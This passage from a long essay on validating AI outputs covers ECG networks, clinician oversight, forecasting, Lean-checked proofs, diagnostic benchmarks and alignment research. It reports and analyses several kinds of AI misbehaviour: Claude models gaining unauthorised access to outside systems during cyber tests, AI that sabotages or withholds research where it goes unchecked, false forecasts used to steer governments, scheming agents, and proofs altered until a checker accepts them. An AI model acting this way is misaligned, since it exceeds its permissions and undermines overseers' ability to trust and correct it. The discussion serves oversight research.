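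The researchers acknowledge that the visible pattern is "only a subset of the signal used by the predictive model". A cardiologist therefore cannot use it to check an alert. If a flagged patient's ECG has no slurring, the network may have detected something else, and a flagged patient with slurring may still have a fairly low risk. The morphing is more useful to scientists, who can now investigate what causes the slurring.

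### Can reliability replace explanation?

If explanations reveal so little, doctors have to decide whether to use such networks without them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that they may. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Because medical theories are often incomplete, he cares more about whether careful testing shows that a tool is accurate than whether doctors can explain it. Saliency maps and morphed ECGs do not provide the full explanation London describes, which would have to connect a recommendation to the causes of disease and to the principles by which doctors act on them.

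The trial of drugs against extra heartbeats supports London's view. Cardiologists had a clear explanation of why suppressing those beats should save lives, but the trial found that two of the drugs killed people. However, London's argument relies on networks being more like drugs than they are. Aspirin is the same chemical everywhere, but the original Mayo network, which found most of the weak hearts at Mayo, missed most of them in the Russian study. Evidence that a network is reliable therefore applies mainly to the kinds of patients and equipment researchers have tested it on.

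Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, go further and argue that explanation software cannot solve the problem of opacity. A program that produces a heat map is itself complicated, so a doctor who relies on the map has to trust that it correctly represents the network. She has exchanged one opaque program for another. They propose *computational reliabilism*, according to which people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They assess reliability by four indicators:

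- verification and validation, which compare outputs with known solutions or experimental data
- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result is an artefact of the model
- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgment of experts

The first three suit AI-ECG well, but the fourth, which interests Durán and Jongsma most, suits it least. A cardiologist can judge whether a study used a sensible reference test, but not whether the network is right about a normal-looking ECG.

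"Most of the time" is also too imprecise. At the four American sites, the updated Mayo network was nearly always right when it cleared a patient, but most of its alerts were false. A doctor with similar patients is therefore justified in believing that an unflagged patient does not have a weak heart, but not that a flagged patient has one.

Rudin, by contrast, proposes that nobody should use a black box for some high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from a Florida county. Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that requires a complete black box, and that an interpretable model might find the same hidden patterns as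 a black box.

ECGs are a harder case for Rudin's argument, because the input is a raw waveform instead of a few meaningful facts about a person. The sudden-death study is a partial test. The researchers turned one of the network's patterns into two simple measurements, and neither had an AUC above 0.58 in lead aVL. This doesn't refute Rudin, because a fair comparison would use a model that combines the slurring with age, sex and the standard ECG measurements. Even if that model also did worse, someone could always suggest another. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a strict version of the rule, in which the deployer has to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. The deployer of an ECG network could show that many good attempts to build such a model had failed, but couldn't prove that none exists.

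Rudin's weaker proposal is more practical. Developers would have to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task, so that hospitals could see how much accuracy the black box adds. This would be easy to do for AI-ECG, and it would expose any network that did little more than estimate age.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam doubt that current explanations can justify a decision about an individual patient. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they recommend thorough validation instead, though they accept that explanations can help developers examine a model. The ECG evidence fits this position, because morphing produced a hypothesis about a group of patients, but nobody has shown that it can separate correct alerts from false ones.

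*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that hospitals also need explanations to allocate medical resources fairly. That argument is stronger when a network can deny someone a scan than when it only adds scans for people who would not otherwise have had one.

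### The doctor as a safeguard

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who cannot reliably detect the errors of complex systems while also caring for patients. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and considers it a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to justify her decision and may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

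The endocrinologist has her own opinion of the nodule, but a cardiologist who receives an alert about a normal-looking ECG may have nothing to compare it with. In the hypothetical screening programme with 10,000 people, the network raised 1,544 alerts, of which 172 were right. If doctors dismiss half of the alerts without being able to tell which are right, they will halve the number of scans but miss about 86 of the 172 patients, and the alerts they do follow will still be right only 11% of the time. Raising the network's threshold would be a better way to save scans, because its scores give some indication of which patients are more likely to be ill.

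#### Experiments with wrong advice

Clinicians can also fail to catch errors when the evidence is in front of them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked what had caused the failure. Without AI, their diagnostic accuracy was 73%. They then saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one that might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was old. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

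| AI predictions shown to clinicians | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. They may help a little when the model is good, as their defenders claim, but these clinicians needed them most when the model was bad. An experiment with written cases may exaggerate the problem, because a doctor at the bedside can ask more questions or order another test, though she usually has less time to think.

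AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automation, especially under time pressure or a heavy workload. It also warns that people become less watchful when a system rarely makes mistakes. With AI-ECG, this danger is greater for negative results than for alerts. A doctor soon learns that many alerts are false, but she may see hundreds of correct negative results before she meets a patient whose weak heart the network has missed. If that patient is breathless, she could trust the negative result and skip a scan she would otherwise have ordered.

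Doctors can also trust a system too little. In EAGLE, half of the flagged patients had no scan, and cardiologists who saw EchoNext's score were still less accurate than EchoNext alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that language models alone can also outperform people with access to the same models on complex medical reasoning tasks. Adding a doctor therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* mentions experimental evidence that human oversight makes people more willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations but doesn't necessarily make the decisions more accurate.

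Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. These are sensible, but a cardiologist could meet all four and still not know whether an alert about a normal-looking ECG was right.

#### What clinicians can still judge

Clinicians often know things that are not in the ECG, such as that a flagged patient had a normal scan last week, already has a diagnosis of heart failure, or is dying of another disease and would not want treatment. They may also notice that the network is being used on someone unlike the people in its validation studies, such as a child or a patient with a pacemaker. This gives them a reason to distrust the output even if they cannot tell whether it is wrong.

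Lawton and colleagues worry that reviewing AI outputs takes clinicians away from this kind of work, which they do best, and turns them into a "sense-check" on the machine. Durán and Jongsma likewise argue that even a reliable output does not settle what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. More accurate predictions would help, but the doctors would still have to decide how much risk of infection justifies the side effects.

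The same division of labour makes sense for AI-ECG. The doctor can decide whether a scan would change the patient's treatment, whether the patient wants it, how soon to do it, and what to do if the result is unclear. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that a clinician cannot inspect the training data or detect on her own that a system's performance has drifted, and assigns those responsibilities to developers and hospitals.

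The law professor Nicholson Price also wants clinicians to have a smaller and clearer role. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he recommends that regulators test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and that experts check random samples once a product is in use. He would like some systems to eventually work safely in places with few doctors.

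For AI-ECG, a trial could measure what a doctor's review adds. Researchers could randomly assign flagged patients either to a doctor, who decides whether to order a scan, or to an automatic scan. If the doctors found almost as many weak hearts with far fewer scans, their review would be worth keeping. If they missed cases in proportion to the scans they skipped, the hospital could do as well by scanning a random selection of the flagged patients.

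## General AI outputs whose results can be checked

Doctors can use AI-ECG outputs that they cannot judge themselves because cardiology meets five conditions, at least most of the time:

- Somebody can observe the right answer, for example with an ultrasound scan.
- The answer comes soon, within a day for an ejection fraction and within a year for a forecast of sudden death.
- There are many cases to count. The Russian study had only 26 weak hearts, so its estimates were rough.
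- People record the answer independently of the network, as in EchoNext's silent deployment, where doctors did not see the flags.
- People can survive the mistakes. A false alarm usually costs a scan, so a hospital can afford to find out how often a network raises one.

Other AI outputs meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Output | What settles it | How soon | Cases needed | Independent of the AI? | Cost of a mistake |
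| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak heart on an ECG | Ultrasound scan | Same day | Hundreds or more | Yes, if its flags don't decide who gets a scan | A needless or missed scan |
| Forecast of a public event | The event | Days to decades | Hundreds or more | Usually | Depends on who acts on it |
| Diagnosis of an old case | The final diagnosis on file | At once | Hundreds | Yes, unless the AI has read it | None in a simulation |
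| Origin of a published number | Repeating the calculation | Minutes | One | Yes | Small |
| Formal mathematical proof | A proof-checking program | Seconds to hours | One | Yes, once a person has confirmed the statement | Others may build on a false result |

The last two kinds of output can be validated from a single case, without knowing how often the AI has been right before, because the check shows whether that particular answer is correct.

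### Forecasting

A forecaster who gives probabilities for public events can be scored once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which was of little use for judging predictions of sudden death because such deaths are so rare, but is more useful for questions that could easily go either way. If an AI gives three events probabilities of 90%, 20% and 60%, and only the first happens, its squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36. Its Brier score is the average of these, 0.41 / 3 ≈ 0.14. Answering 50% every time would give a worse score of 0.25.

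A forecaster cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is zero only when q equals p. The second part is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and nobody knows how large it is for elections or wars. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten disagree about whether superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, are already close to the limit this sets.

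It takes many questions to tell two good forecasters apart. Suppose each event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 70% while the other says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score (squared error) is better by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error after about 340 independent questions.

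The Forecasting Research Institute uses ForecastBench to test how well models and people predict future events. In October 2025 it reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better. It extrapolated that models would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. If that trend has held, the best AI forecasters are now roughly level with the best people, though an extrapolation is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. Some people already make money with AI forecasts. A commenter quotes an Astral Codex Ten passage about a man whose AI had taken all the easy money on Kalshi, a prediction market. Profit is a kind of outcome test, but it only compares the AI with other traders, and people whose AIs lost money are less likely to talk about it.

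#### When the answers leak

Waiting for predicted events takes time, so developers often test models on questions whose answers are already known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the answers can leak into such tests. A model may have read about the event during training. If it can search the web, a filter meant to admit only old pages may let through one that someone edited later.

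The way questions are selected can also reveal their answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects old questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" and keeps only those that already have an answer. Nearly all the answers will be yes, because a no usually can't be confirmed until 2030. A model that gave a probability of 99% every time would get an excellent score without using any information about the events.

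Archived ECGs had a similar problem when doctors recorded them after the diagnosis. The remedy is the same, so researchers have to record the forecasts before anybody knows the answers.

A forecast that people trust can change the event it predicts. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten uses the example of whether colds will become half as common. That depends on whether people use nasal sprays and refit buildings, and the forecast may affect whether they do. Another commenter worries that a misaligned AI could use false predictions to steer governments. Its Brier score would not expose this if making the predictions caused them to come true.

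### A discovery that anyone can reproduce

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes a puzzle about a widely used standard for digital signatures, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000. The standard lists elliptic curves, the mathematical objects the signatures rely on. Each curve has a published seed, a 20-byte string that a fixed scrambling procedure turns into part of the curve's definition. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them, so some people suspected it had searched for seeds that gave curves it could break. The most popular story was that Jerry Solinas, who worked for the agency, made the seeds by scrambling a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

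An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the real origin of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had initialized with the current time.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that he wrote his own program to check this. He had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier. The program starts the generator with a timestamp, takes 20 bytes at a time and tries each batch as a seed, rejecting any that gives an unsuitable curve. With the timestamp for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd batch is the published seed of a curve called P-256. Six timestamps produce ten published seeds this way.

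A coincidence is practically impossible. There are about 2^26 seconds in 1997 and 1998, and trying 8,000 batches for each second gives about 2^39 candidates. A 20-byte seed has 2^160 possible values, so the chance that any candidate would match a given seed by luck is about 1 in 2^121. The answer would still be valid even if nobody understood how Claude found it or most of Claude's other answers about cryptography were wrong.

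The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why the others are missing.

Most people also care less about where the seeds came from than about whether the curves have a backdoor, and no program can settle that by finding a match. Valsorda argues convincingly that the curves don't have one, but people have to follow the argument to be convinced. One proposed way of planting a weakness needed about 2^70 seeds to choose from. Somebody who could pick any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 suitable seeds after it would have had only about 2^26 × 2^4 = 2^30.

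### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small program called its kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, even in proofs far too long for anyone to read.

If a proof assistant's kernel works properly, any proof it accepts is valid, whatever the record of the AI that wrote it. Validating a network, by contrast, only shows how often it tends to be right. Checking a proof also differs from an outcome test because nobody waits for an event or measures anything. However, the kernel only establishes that the proof proves a particular formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematician meant.

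Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, shows how a Lean statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In a short Lean version that looks right, the claim covers all natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

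People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If somebody defines a term so strictly that nothing satisfies it, any theorem about everything that satisfies it is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a very short proof.

Some statements are too long for an expert to check at a glance because they depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the catalogue's exceptions, and thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence against some mistakes. If a definition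 described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the catalogue and the theorem would be false. But a mistake that only added an extra entry would leave the theorem true, so a proof could not reveal it.

#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

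About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Lean had not necessarily checked all their main results. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything. Xena's author expects the formal statements to hold up, but says nobody has checked them systematically yet.

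OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had Lean code, which would have exposed the error if it had covered the faulty step. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 manuscripts without code is a low rate, and Xena still counted only three in mid-November, but withdrawals reveal only the errors that somebody has found.

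#### Can the checker be wrong?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but the proof checker Lean accepted it. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces this to a missing check in Lean's kernel. A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof, because Kumar had used a week-old version of nanoda with an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

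In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche can never accept a contradiction. Mathematicians still have to trust the official kernel, which checked that proof, and the consistency of set theory, which the proof assumes. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

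Checking large proofs also takes a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Xena's author could not check it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and finds that the Lean proof does not match the written one. An AI that gets stuck on a flawed step while translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, leaving the flaw in the written proof. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument cannot rely on the Lean check.

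Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than problems that no computer program can solve. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but an expert may still be able to work out what a particular theorem means.

### Diagnosing cases that doctors have solved

Researchers can score a diagnosis immediately if they use an old case whose final diagnosis is known. Microsoft used this method to test MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model simulates a panel of five doctors, and published the results in *Science* in October 2026.

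*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a test in which the AI receives a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. A second program, the gatekeeper, answers from the full case report and makes up a realistic result if the report does not contain one. Once the AI commits to a diagnosis, a third program compares it with the one on file and grades it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

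DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) recounts one of the cases. A patient had been falling for months, had weak legs, bruises and bleeding gums, and had lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had had stomach surgery and rarely ate fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials and 22% for physicians without them. On a set of emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, but hospitals would normally give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams, so the test does not show that MAI-DxO would beat the doctors who usually handle them.

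The journal publishes the diagnoses, so a model trained after a case appeared may have had the answer in its training data, as can happen in forecasting tests. This probably does not explain the whole result, because the AI did nearly as well on the emergency cases, which come from hospital records that only approved researchers can download.

The simulation also differs from medical practice in ways that more cases would not fix. Every case in the journal has a diagnosis worth publishing, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how often the AI would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a passing virus. Invented test results might lead the AI toward or away from the answer in ways that real ones would not. SDBench counts the cost of tests, but a test's cost does not measure its danger to the patient. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*,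 argue that evaluations of such systems should also assess their reasoning and the safety of the steps they take.

No one received treatment because of these diagnoses, either. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. EAGLE and TRICORDER showed how much can go wrong between a correct output and a benefit to the patient. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

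Results for Microsoft's diagnostic AI may apply only to the version that the hospital uses. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and the best scores came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If Microsoft switches to another model, somebody will have to measure the system's accuracy again.

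### Research that people can only think about

Developers also want AI systems to do research, including research on how to keep AI safe. In Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a clear numerical measure improved.
- In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is correct.
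- In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or futurism, they have no experiment or formal method to rely on and can only think about whether the work is right.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, because people have a good record of judging such work. They have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress on conceptual questions. Some AI safety research is conceptual, and a mistake in it could do much more harm than a mistake in most other fields.

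A single project can raise both empirical and conceptual questions. Suppose an AI invents a way to detect deception, and an experiment shows that the method catches 90% of the lies that researchers trained a model to tell. The experiment settles how well the method works on those lies, but whether it would also catch lies that nobody trained a much more capable model to tell is partly a conceptual question.

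People can evaluate AI-generated research itself or the process that produced it. Other AI systems may help people judge the research, but Carlsmith doubts this would let untrained workers evaluate new work in string theory. To evaluate the process, people study how an AI behaves on tasks where they can judge its work, then estimate how it will behave on tasks where they cannot.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental safety research first. AI systems would run many experiments on evaluation methods, and people would then use the improved methods to judge conceptual work. This order is sensible, but it works only if an AI's good behaviour on tasks that people can judge is a guide to its behaviour on other tasks. An AI that was secretly working against its developers could do honest work wherever they could check it and sabotage the rest. It could also withhold good research it was able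 to do, and checking the research it did hand over would not reveal what was missing.

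## Where outcomes come too late, too rarely or can be gamed

Much of the advice that people may want from more capable AI systems does not meet the conditions that let cardiologists validate AI-ECG. Failures may be too rare to count or appear too late to act on, and reviewers may not recognise them. The system may also behave differently when nobody is counting failures.

### Failures too rare to count

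Suppose a system has handled n cases without a dangerous failure. If the cases are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, researchers rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

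n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3 / n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

The Taiwanese mortality trial had 15,965 patients. If an alert system handled that many cases without causing a particular serious harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 3 / 15,965, or about 1.9 in 10,000. A health system that used it on a million patients a year might cause 188 such harms annually. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take three million cases without that harm, and a single occurrence among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

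The limit is an upper bound on the true rate, not an estimate of it. An engineer who knows how the system works may have good reasons to think the true rate is far lower, but those reasons need support other than the clean record.

#### When cases fail together

Cases are rarely independent. The trial's 15,965 patients shared 39 physicians, an average of about 409 each. If some physicians misread the alerts, harms would cluster among their patients, and the record would contain less information than the same number of independent cases. The correction for clustering that Ahmed and colleagues applied to EAGLE gives a rough idea of how much information would be lost.

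| Correlation between patients of the same physician | Equivalent number of independent cases | Highest failure rate compatible with a clean record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15,965 | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| 0.0017 (the value used for EAGLE) | about 9,400 | 3.2 in 10,000 |
| 0.05 | about 750 | 40 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 39 | about 740 in 10,000 |

Nobody can tell from a clean record which row applies, because a record without failures cannot show whether failures cluster. The correlation may be high for AI systems, because every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same flaws, including any that only an unusual situation triggers. Millions of cases could all be clean just because that situation never arose.

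Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the choice of which cases to count matters. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet.

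Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But Anthropic's first search covered only about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search found three incidents, or one in 47,000, about 2,500 times the overall rate. Most of the 481 million transcripts are therefore irrelevant to predicting what Claude would do the next time a test goes wrong in this way.

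Somebody also has to notice the failures. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company found them while it was assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If a search detects only a share s of all failures, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (s × n),

so a search that misses half of them doubles the limit. In the larger search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. How many unknown incidents it would have missed depends partly on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other Claude models.

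#### Creating the rare situation on purpose

Developers can simulate rare situations instead of waiting for them to arise. Suppose a dangerous opportunity comes up once in 10,000 ordinary sessions. If testers simulate it 3,000 times and the model never misbehaves, its failure rate in that situation is at most about 0.1%, or one failure in 10 million ordinary sessions. To reach the same limit by observing ordinary sessions alone, testers would need 30 million sessions without a failure.

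This is a large saving, but only if the testers have thought of the situation and the model behaves in the simulation as it would in reality. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) to be flexible across uses. Nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions and failures in advance.

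Limiting what a system can do avoids the counting problem. A model without an internet connection cannot break into a distant company's computers, whatever its failure rate. In Anthropic's case, however, the limit failed. Developers therefore need evidence about their safeguards as well as their models. One configuration mistake can affect a whole set of tests.

### Advice that only the damage proves wrong

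A doctor who doubts an AI-ECG's estimate of ejection fraction can often check it the same day. But a company that asks an AI system whether it is safe to release a more powerful one may not learn that the advice was bad until the release has done harm.

One-off decisions also have no control group. The Taiwanese researchers could estimate the alerts' effect because thousands of similar patients had physicians who did not receive the alerts. A government that follows an AI system's advice in a crisis has no such comparison, so if the crisis ends well, the government cannot tell whether it would have ended well without the advice.

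People already make one-off decisions on advice that nobody has validated, so it would be odd to reject AI advice only because it hasn't been validated. The alternative is usually human advisers, who also have little track record on such decisions. But a government can consult advisers with different backgrounds and see where they disagree, whereas copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. If many governments consult the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

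#### Starting small

When people can divide a decision into stages, they can start with a few users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. By the rule of three, after n cases without a failure, the failure rate may still be as high as 3/n, so a next stage with ten times as many cases could produce 10n × 3/n = 30 failures on average. Thirty needless scans would be a nuisance, but if each failure could kill thousands of people, a first stage without failures would not be nearly enough to justify the second.

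Staged use can also fail if the harm appears only after the next stage begins, or if a small stage doesn't show what a large one would do. For example, a flawed trading program might lose a little money at one bank but cause a crash once most banks use it.

#### Watching for early signs

Developers can also look for an early indicator, something that should happen before the harm does. This is a surrogate outcome, so its usefulness depends on how well it predicts the harm. It also has to appear early enough for people to respond.

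Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the danger that AI will automate or greatly speed up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and says the company's report understated how much AI was accelerating its research. METR had extensive access to private data, and published its conclusion on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. A warning recognised four months late is still useful if the danger takes years to develop, but if the danger takes six months, most of the time to respond has gone.

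There is no consensus on how long the dangerous period would be. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even for the next few months, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

It therefore makes sense to rely on unvalidated advice mainly for decisions that people can undo. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Monitoring that catches a reversible harm a day later may prevent most of the damage, whereas an irreversible harm has to be stopped beforehand. But waiting for validation can also do irreversible harm. If the mortality alerts work as well as the Taiwanese trial suggests, patients whom they could have saved die while other hospitals wait for a second trial.

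### Research without an agreed outcome

For some work, waiting does not help because nobody agrees on what would count as a right answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that this could undermine plans to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Carlsmith worried about an AI that deliberately sabotages such research, but Bowkis and colleagues examine what could go wrong without sabotage.

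In one plan, each generation of agents helps people study the next. This work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimated probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors. One mistaken assessment could therefore result in scheming agents helping with the next assessment.

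Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a clear standard of success. A *fuzzy task* lacks one, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. People can still supervise some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how they can tell. The worrying tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

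Alignment research requires at least two such judgments. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system. They also have to combine many uncertain results into a single probability.

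Other sciences have recovered from bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon it. That error lasted for decades without serious harm, but developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

#### Errors that reviewers miss

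Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes in these tasks to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 100 results are wrong and that reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones. They reject 45 results and accept 55, of which 5 are wrong (9%). If training then changes the kind of mistakes the agent makes, but not the number, so that reviewers catch only half, they reject 25 results and accept 75, of which 25 are wrong (33%). Reviewers could mistake the drop in rejections for progress, although the accepted results have become less reliable.

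Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

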